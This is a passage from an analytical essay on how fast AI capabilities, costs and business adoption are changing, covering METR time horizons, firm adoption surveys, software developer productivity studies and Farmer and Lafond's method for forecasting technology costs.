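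OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is between a fifth and more than two-thirds cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, depending on the measure. OpenAI set the new model's token prices 20% lower, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI says the model also produced 22% fewer output tokens on one set of professional projects, which together with the lower price makes the output about 38% cheaper. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reports a higher score at less than a third of the earlier model's cost.

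Comparisons between companies are even less certain. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. But OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a setting called "xhigh", and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, over longer periods, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Even the slowest of those rates halves the price in under four months, but the range is too wide to show whether the fall is speeding up. Lower prices also don't necessarily mean lower bills. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from about $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October.

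### AI accuracy at forecasting

Forecasting is a form of decision support whose success can be measured clearly, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers during training.

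In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

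The ForecastBench record shows steady improvement up to 2025, with no sign of acceleration. A constant gain in points is linear progress, and it can't last, because the score can't fall below zero and some events will always be uncertain. Going from 0.101 to 0.081 may also be much harder than the equal step from 0.121 to 0.101.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run quarterly tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of its professional forecasters. The professionals won all four from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and their lead did not narrow over that year. The questions changed each quarter, so the margins are only a rough measure of the bots' progress.

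### Tidy tests and a 50% success rate

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Much of that work differs from METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. METR agrees that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and when it scored their work as a whole. The people who did METR's tasks were also new to each one. An employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to eight hours of that employee's work.

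METR's main reply is evidence about the rate of progress. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length. If the time horizon for real work is shorter than the one measured in tests by a constant factor, both double at the same rate. A constant delay in putting new chips to use likewise leaves the doubling time unchanged.

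Naam argues that the lag is growing. From data Google and OpenAI released about their staff's use of AI, he calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the lag would stay at about five doublings, or less than two years at 130 days per doubling. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

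OpenAI's own figures seem to show faster progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The formula for the success curve can reconcile the two accounts. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, we can calculate h and b from two success rates.

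| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they are much shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, the figures understate the progress.

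This is relevant to the objection that 50% success is too low for decisions. METR replies that on its own tests the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and it expects the same at higher rates. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this holds in real work. Even with equal doubling times, the horizons at different success rates would be very different. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

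The reliability a user needs depends on whether a person or the model makes the decision. A model that is right half the time can be useful decision support if a person can quickly recognise its wrong answers, but a 50% error rate would rarely be acceptable in decision automation. Progress measured at a 50% success rate can therefore be fast while the range of decisions that are safe to automate grows slowly.

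Progress on tasks that depend on judgment is the hardest to fit to a growth curve. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

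### Which measures show acceleration

The capability measures are easier to compare when converted to how many times a time horizon doubles per year, although they cover different tasks and success rates. The ECI rows use Naam's five-point rule, and the last two rows use the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures.

| Measure | Period | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
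| METR, 50% horizon | 2023–2025 | 2.8 |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2024–2025 | 4.1 |
| ECI | since late 2024 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's version of the ECI | since August 2025 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 50% | March–October 2026 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 80% | March–October 2026 | 0.6 |

METR's time horizons support the view that progress accelerated around 2024, subject to the reservations about tasks and measurement error. The ECI gives little sign that progress has sped up further since then. OpenAI's figures are compatible with exponential progress at 50% success, but they cover only two dates, which is too few to show whether the rate is changing.

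The best evidence of more recent acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR examined these data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models, and reported on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it called that share very uncertain. The argument for accelerating innovation depends on this kind of feedback.

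The finding has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

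In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. If he is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up once, to about twice its earlier rate. Super-exponential growth would require the rate to keep rising, and a year of data from one company is too short a record to show that.

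## Why adoption does not simply follow capability

METR's time horizons have no fixed upper limit and can keep doubling for a long time, whereas adoption cannot exceed 100% and often stops well below it. People also adopt technologies for reasons that have little to do with performance, such as what a competitor has bought or what a regulator will pay for. Researchers often use one of two models to describe diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population.

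### The logistic and Bass models

The logistic model assumes that people take up a technology through contact with those who already use it. Let S be the share of users, K the ceiling, and r the growth rate at the very start. Then

dS/dt = r · S · (1 − S/K)

While almost nobody uses the technology, the bracket is close to 1 and S grows exponentially. As S rises, more of each user's contacts are users already, and percentage growth slows. At half the ceiling it has fallen to half of r, although the gain in percentage points is then at its largest. The solution is the S-curve

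S(t) = K / (1 + (K/S0 − 1) · e^(−rt))

where S0 is the starting share. The ratio S/(K − S), which compares users with those who have yet to adopt, grows exponentially the whole way. Its logarithm is a straight line, which gives forecasters a way to check whether a series is logistic.

The model doesn't explain where the first users come from. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing professor, added people who adopt independently. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, his equation is

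dF/dt = (p + qF) · (1 − F)

Here p is the rate at which non-users adopt on their own, perhaps because of an advertisement or a new rule, and qF is the additional rate due to earlier adopters. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, typical values for consumer products, 3.6% have adopted after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. The equation becomes the logistic if p is zero. If q is zero, growth slows from the start and never has an exponential phase.

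Suppose now that 1% of firms use a technology and that use initially doubles every year, so that r is 0.69.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Logistic, 20% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% | 15% |

After three years the two S-curves are only about a point and a half apart, yet one levels off at all firms and the other at a fifth of them. In practice a forecaster also has to estimate r, which makes the ceiling even harder to infer. If the ceiling is 20% but use initially doubles every ten and a quarter months, the shares in the first three years are 2.1%, 4.2% and 7.5%, almost the same as in the middle column. By year six the share is 17%, compared with 39% in the middle column. A random sample of 20,000 firms measures a share of 4% to within about 0.3 points, which is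 barely enough to tell the two curves apart in year two, so early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

### Surveys of AI use in firms

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023, in a survey that runs every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses a round. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions".

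| Date | Wording | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Goods or services | about 4% |
| September 2024 | Goods or services | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Goods or services | 9.6% |
| December 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

The 2023 figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The next two are derived from Allen's (2026) calculation, in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, of 68% growth, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025. The May figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the July figure from Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

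Joined together, the two series show adoption nearly doubling in three months, mostly because the question's wording changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out that firms use AI heavily in marketing and administration, which the old question missed. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The paper concludes that the apparent slowness of American firms was "mostly illusory". But the true level is still uncertain, because the paper's European comparison predicted that 34% of US firms were using AI in early 2025, twice the share the new question found at the end of that year.

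The old series looks roughly exponential, with growth of around 40% in its first year and 68% in its second. The new series is too short to classify, because a rise from 18% to 22% in seven months passes through 20.0% at the midpoint if it is linear and 19.9% if it is exponential. The rise equals growth of about 41% a year, or a doubling time of two years, while METR's time horizons were doubling every few months. Percentage growth is slower than under the old question, which could be an early sign of saturation or a result of counting a different set of firms.

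One claim that AI adoption had plateaued has already proved wrong. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as flatlining after employment-weighted use slipped to 11%, but use rose again in 2026. Firms' own plans were a better forecast. Around the turn of the year, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study using Census data, reported that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and it did. In July, firms expected adoption to rise another three percentage points over the following six months.

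McKinsey's annual survey gives much higher figures because its respondents are a different group of people. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 88% a year earlier. The series is levelling off, as it also seemed to be between 2020 and 2023, when the share moved between 50% and 56%. A logistic curve fitted to those years would have put the ceiling in the mid-fifties. Then generative AI arrived, and in 2024 the share passed 70% under the same definition, so a ceiling estimated for one version of a technology may not hold for the next.

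Agents, the systems closest to decision automation, are still spreading, but only among larger organisations. The share of organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Two measurements are too few to tell whether that growth is linear or exponential. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit also stayed flat, at 37%, although half said AI helped them personally to make better decisions.

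### Two longer records

Hospitals provide a nearly complete adoption curve for decision support. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) has repeatedly asked US hospitals whether doctors enter prescriptions into a computer that checks them and gives advice. The first two figures below come from *ASHP National Survey Tracks Pharmacy Trends Over Time* (2011), the third from *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* (2014), and the last from Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2017).

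| Survey | Hospitals with the system | Users per non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| 2010 | 18.9% | 0.23 |
| 2013 | 65.2% | 1.9 |
| 2016 | 96% | 24 |

Hospitals' adoption of electronic records has followed an S-curve to its ceiling, but a single logistic curve doesn't fit it. The ratio of users to non-users rose about eightfold between the early 2000s and 2010, then eightfold again in only three years. Growth sped up because a 2009 law offered hospitals federal payments for using electronic records in specified ways, with later penalties for those that didn't. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, written as the incentives were coming in, reported that only 6.9% of community hospitals had even a basic system for entering orders. In Bass's terms, the law raised p. Nobody could have predicted the acceleration from trends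 in the software's performance.

Near-universal adoption also did not mean that hospitals had good decision support. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* tracked results from a test in which hospitals enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients and see whether the software catches them. The average score for basic checks, such as allergies, rose from 69.8% in 2009 to 85.6% in 2018. The score for advanced checks rose from 29.6% to 46.1%, less than two percentage points a year, while adoption went from rare to almost complete.

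Industrial robots have spread more slowly and for longer. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 1.06 million in operation worldwide in 2010, 1.63 million in 2015, 3.0 million in 2020 and 4.66 million in 2024. Over the whole period the stock doubled every six and a half years on average, and growth was close to exponential until about 2021. Since then factories have installed roughly 520,000 to 555,000 robots each year, with no clear trend, so growth has been closer to linear. If installations stayed at 540,000 a year and each robot lasted 12 years, the stock would level off at about 6.5 million.

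The number of robots in use doesn't show how widely factories have adopted them, or whether factories everywhere have as many as they could use. A few industries, notably cars and electronics, own a large share of them. A Census Bureau survey covering 2016 to 2018 found robots in only about 2% of American firms.

### Why firms wait

A new system has to work with the records and software a firm already has. Tran reports that, in a February 2026 Census survey, about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task. Many had bought access to a chatbot without connecting it to their work. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey of workers at small firms, in which 47% named privacy or security as a barrier, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% named a lack of skills.

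Trust and liability matter more as a system moves from support to automation. The doctors who overrode 92% of drug alerts could do so because the final choice was theirs. Someone who remains responsible for a decision has good reason to check the software's advice, but checking takes up some of the time the software saves. If nobody checks, the firm has to know who pays for a mistake. In 2018, US regulators authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Unusually, its maker agreed to accept liability for the program's errors. Regulation can slow adoption by requiring approval or human review, but it can also speed adoption up considerably, as it did in the hospitals.

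Garcia Luna (2026) found in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. If they are right, adoption can't rise very high. But they may be judging AI by how they work now, which the history of electric power suggests can be misleading.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factories adopted electricity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The first factories to use electricity usually replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of by their distance from a shaft,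 use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

All of this worked best in a new factory, and an owner with a sound steam plant had little reason to abandon it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and just over half by about 1920. If that share followed a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, it would initially have doubled about every 4.7 years. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electrification.

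The comparison has limits, since a firm can install software without putting up a building, though changing job descriptions, approval rules and training is harder. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents whose organisations gain most from AI are much more likely than others to have redesigned their work around it. That fits David's account, although good management might explain both the redesign and the gains.

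Long delays between invention and use, like electricity's, were normal. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it then takes to spread among the country's firms, so they aren't comparable with Power's estimates of two to eight years for chips to reach decision support.

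### More code than software

Software developers face few of these obstacles. They understand the tools, can test the results quickly and can start using a new model the day it comes out. Their work also leaves a record at every stage. A developer saves related changes as a "commit", then proposes adding them to the main program in a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews. Developers later package a version for users as a "release".

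Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

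| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

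Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. To see how strong this is, let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human review, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

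Y = (½ · C^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the output from unlimited code then passes through a second stage of the same kind, the final gain is 10%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the logic is the same as in Amdahl's law for processor cores, with human reviewers as the part that can't run faster.

The study may understate the benefit. Releases vary in size, and developers could be putting more improvements into each one. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

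*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such company, a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months, and the firm placed no limit on their spending on AI tools. In the study's data, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The firm met its target, but only in the tenth month.

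Very little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They attribute the rest of the doubling to changes that affected the whole firm. They found no sign that people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter increase was not statistically significant.

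Reviewers became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests each handled doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not drop suddenly, although that measure would miss many defects. The firm in effect moved part of its quality control from decision support towards decision automation because people could not keep up.

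The two studies are more consistent than they appear from their headline numbers. He and colleagues measured merged pull requests, which come in the middle of the production process, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. He and colleagues did not measure how much customers benefited. The studies differ on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues find that output rises with a developer's accumulated use, but can't separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, and found that the effect fell, leveled off, and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 was released. They attribute the growth to better models. If they are right, late adopters get most of the benefit at once. If experience matters more, late adopters have months of learning ahead, and the delay between capability and output will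 be harder to shorten.

Broader effects were smaller when AI coding tools were less capable. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised programmers' code output by 3.6%.

### Fast adoption and light use

General-purpose chatbots seem to contradict much of this. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites national survey evidence that people have taken up generative AI as rapidly as they took up personal computers in the 1980s. The usual causes of delay hardly apply to individual users, because a chatbot needs no new equipment, costs little or nothing to try, and doesn't require an employer's decision.

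They apply much more to someone who relies on the tool all day, so it is better to compare how intensively people use it. Allen reports results for American workers from a November 2025 survey.

| Generative AI at work | Share of workers | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40.7% | +9.7 points |
| At least once in the past week | 35.2% | +8.9 points |
| Every day in the past week | 12.0% | +2.9 points |

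All three shares grew by about a third, so daily users were 29% of all users in both years. This means AI was reaching more people without becoming a bigger part of the typical user's work. The daily figure also depends on which months are compared. Mint, using the same survey, found 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later, which looks flat.

Firms show a similar gap between wide adoption and light use. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that the share of service firms in its region using AI rose from 40% to more than 60% in a year, but that use tends to be concentrated among a small share of their workers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of people who had attended a Goldman Sachs business programme, an atypical group. Their adoption rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% and then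 86%, slowing as it neared saturation, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, reports that they used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten had seen no effect on their firm's productivity over three years.

Most of this use is decision support or simpler help with writing. MHL News reports that 64% of small-business workers who use AI use it mainly for personal productivity, and only 6% say they automate work with minimal human involvement. Chatbots have spread rapidly, but that is weak evidence of how quickly organisations will hand over decisions to AI.

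Intensity of use can still grow very fast once people have built a tool into their work. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, doubling about every two months. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7 over the same nine months. At that rate, they would take almost a year to double.

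## How well cost and performance trends can be extrapolated

A company's spending on an AI coding tool can double every two months for most of a year, but not for a decade. The cost of a transistor, however, fell quickly for decades at a fairly steady percentage rate. To test how far ahead such trends can be forecast, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made thousands of forecasts, each using only earlier data, and derived a formula for the expected size of the errors.

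### A random walk with drift

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost per unit in year t, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond's model is

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, so a drift of −0.10 means cost typically falls by about 10% a year. The noise is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each year's change applies to the previous year's cost, so a shock has a lasting effect.

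A random walk forecast differs from the more common method, which fits a straight line to the log costs, mainly in where it starts. If a shortage makes a technology 20% more expensive, a forecaster who extends the fitted line expects the cost to return to that line. The random walk starts from the new, higher cost and applies the usual rate of progress from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

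The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift, which is simply the average of the past m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent of one another, the forecast error has variance

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each of the next τ years adds a shock with variance σ². Good and bad years partly cancel, so the standard deviation from these shocks grows only with the square root of τ.

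The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecaster applies the same estimate in each of the τ years of the forecast, which multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so with ten yearly changes, error in the drift adds more variance than future shocks do once the forecast extends beyond ten years.

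Suppose σ is 0.15, m is 30 and τ is 10. The variance is then 0.0225 × (10 + 3.33) = 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.55. Since e^0.55 is about 1.7, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the forecast cost by about 1.7. With a drift of −0.10, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, and the range within one standard deviation is 21% to 64%. With only five past changes instead of 30, the factor would be 2.3.

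### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

For most of their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond took each possible date in a record and estimated the drift and noise from only the six years of costs up to that date, which give five yearly changes. They then forecast every later year for up to 20 years, producing 6,391 forecasts.

The raw errors are hard to compare because they are usually larger for memory chips than for milk, and larger for 20-year forecasts than for one-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the estimated σ and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow the same Student's t distribution, whatever the technology or the number of years ahead. This distribution is bell-shaped but has fatter tails than the normal distribution, because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of σ.

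The errors did grow with time much as the formula implies, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice what the formula gives with independent noise. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlation between one year's shock and the next, some of which can arise simply because many of the records are yearly averages. They changed the model to

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + v(t+1) + θ · v(t)

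where v is the new shock in each year and θ is the share of it that carries over into the following year's change. With θ at 0.63, the errors for all the technologies and all 20 forecast lengths collapsed onto a single curve close to the predicted one. In the illustration above, this correction raises the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.74, or from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.1.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the errors match, so the match in overall size doesn't independently confirm their method. Their estimates of θ from individual records averaged only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. It is more impressive that one value worked for every forecast length from one year to 20. Beyond 11 years, progress also seemed slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

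When Farmer and Lafond increased the data behind each forecast from 4 years to 16, the errors shrank by about as much as they would if each technology's average rate of progress were constant. If rates of progress had been rising steadily, the older data would have been misleading and longer records should have helped less. For most of these technologies, then, the record favours exponential progress over super-exponential progress. Computers may be an exception, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found super-exponential improvement over long periods. They suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

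Technologies that improve faster also tend to have noisier costs. The table applies the corrected formula to four of the records to forecast costs ten years ahead. The last column divides the standard deviation by the yearly rate of progress, which gives roughly the error in the predicted date when cost reaches a given level.

| Technology | Drift μ | σ | Central forecast, share of starting cost | One standard deviation | Same error in years |
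|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.7% | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 |
| DRAM memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.1% | factor of 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 37% | factor of 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | 55% | factor of 1.6 | 7.5 |

A forecast of memory prices could easily be wrong by a factor of six, which amounts to about four years at the usual rate of progress. The solar forecast has a much smaller price error, but its timing is much less certain. The error in years matters more to someone planning a decision support system that will become affordable when memory costs a tenth as much.

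The same formula is also a reason for caution about forecasts for new products. When a forecaster has to estimate σ as well as μ, the expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes on record. The error doubles with five changes and becomes infinite with three. Many AI services have only four annual prices on record, which give three changes, too few for this method to produce a useful range.

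### Solar modules and coal

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. Coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Its price moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond could not reject the hypothesis that its drift is zero.

If the drift is zero, the best forecast for the price of coal is today's price, with a range that widens with each year ahead. The lack of a downward trend limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can become, because fuel makes up about 40% of its cost. A typical plant turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Even if engineers could double that share, the fuel cost per unit of electricity would only halve, while the price of solar modules halves in about seven years. Nuclear power,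 which is about as old as practical solar cells, became two to three times more expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond examined.

These differences in drift can matter more than a large initial cost advantage. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost stayed level on average. If solar's cost falls by 10% a year, its central forecast matches the competitor's after 11 years, but solar then has only a 50% chance of being cheaper. Even if the competitor's cost never changed, the corrected formula puts that chance at just 78% after 20 years.

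Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules up to 2030, using a drift of −0.10, a σ of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The table compares their forecast with later prices, which are now sufficient for a first check. All prices are in 2013 dollars, and those in the last column were converted using approximate US inflation.

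| Year | Central forecast | Range within one standard deviation | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | $0.23, global average |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.11–0.56 | $0.05–0.07, Chinese modules |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.09–0.53 | $0.09, Chinese modules, expected in January |

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the 2023 price of modules as $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. The forecast was about 30% too high after ten years. That error is well within the forecast's range and equals roughly two and a half years of progress at the assumed rate.

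The later prices are further from the central forecast, but they are also less comparable with it. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Chinese modules sold for $0.07 to $0.09 a watt in 2024 and 2025. This was already below the central forecast for 2030, but it was also less than the modules cost to make. Manufacturers kept selling because stopping their production lines would have been worse, so their prices overstated the progress of the technology.

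Prices then began to recover. pv magazine's *Solar module prices lagging behind soaring silver costs* (2026) reported that the price of silver, a material used in solar cells, had risen by more than 180% in a year. China also announced that it would end a 9% export tax rebate in April. Qi's *Chinese solar firms eye price hikes amid silver surge* reported in January that Trina Solar had raised its prices to 0.85–0.89 yuan a watt, or roughly $0.12. pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) reported that same price as the forecast for the second half of the year. PV Tech's *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy* reported that the consultancy expected the rise to be short-lived.

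A rise from $0.08 to $0.12 adds 0.4 to the log price, nearly three times the σ in the forecast. The random walk forecast would have started from the loss-making price and included no recovery. Someone who knew the manufacturers' costs could have made a better forecast. But for forecasts over a decade or more, the long-run rate mattered more than this episode.

Costs also kept falling at about that rate after a large change in who made the modules. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the cost of solar electricity fell by a factor of about 1,000 between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese modules entered world markets in large numbers, and has fallen by a factor of about 10 since 2006. Both figures imply a fall of somewhat more than 10% a year. This supports Farmer and Lafond's view that a long trend can continue even when its causes change from decade to decade.

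### Time or cumulative production

Farmer and Lafond's model is a noisy version of a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law can be written as

cost = a · X^b

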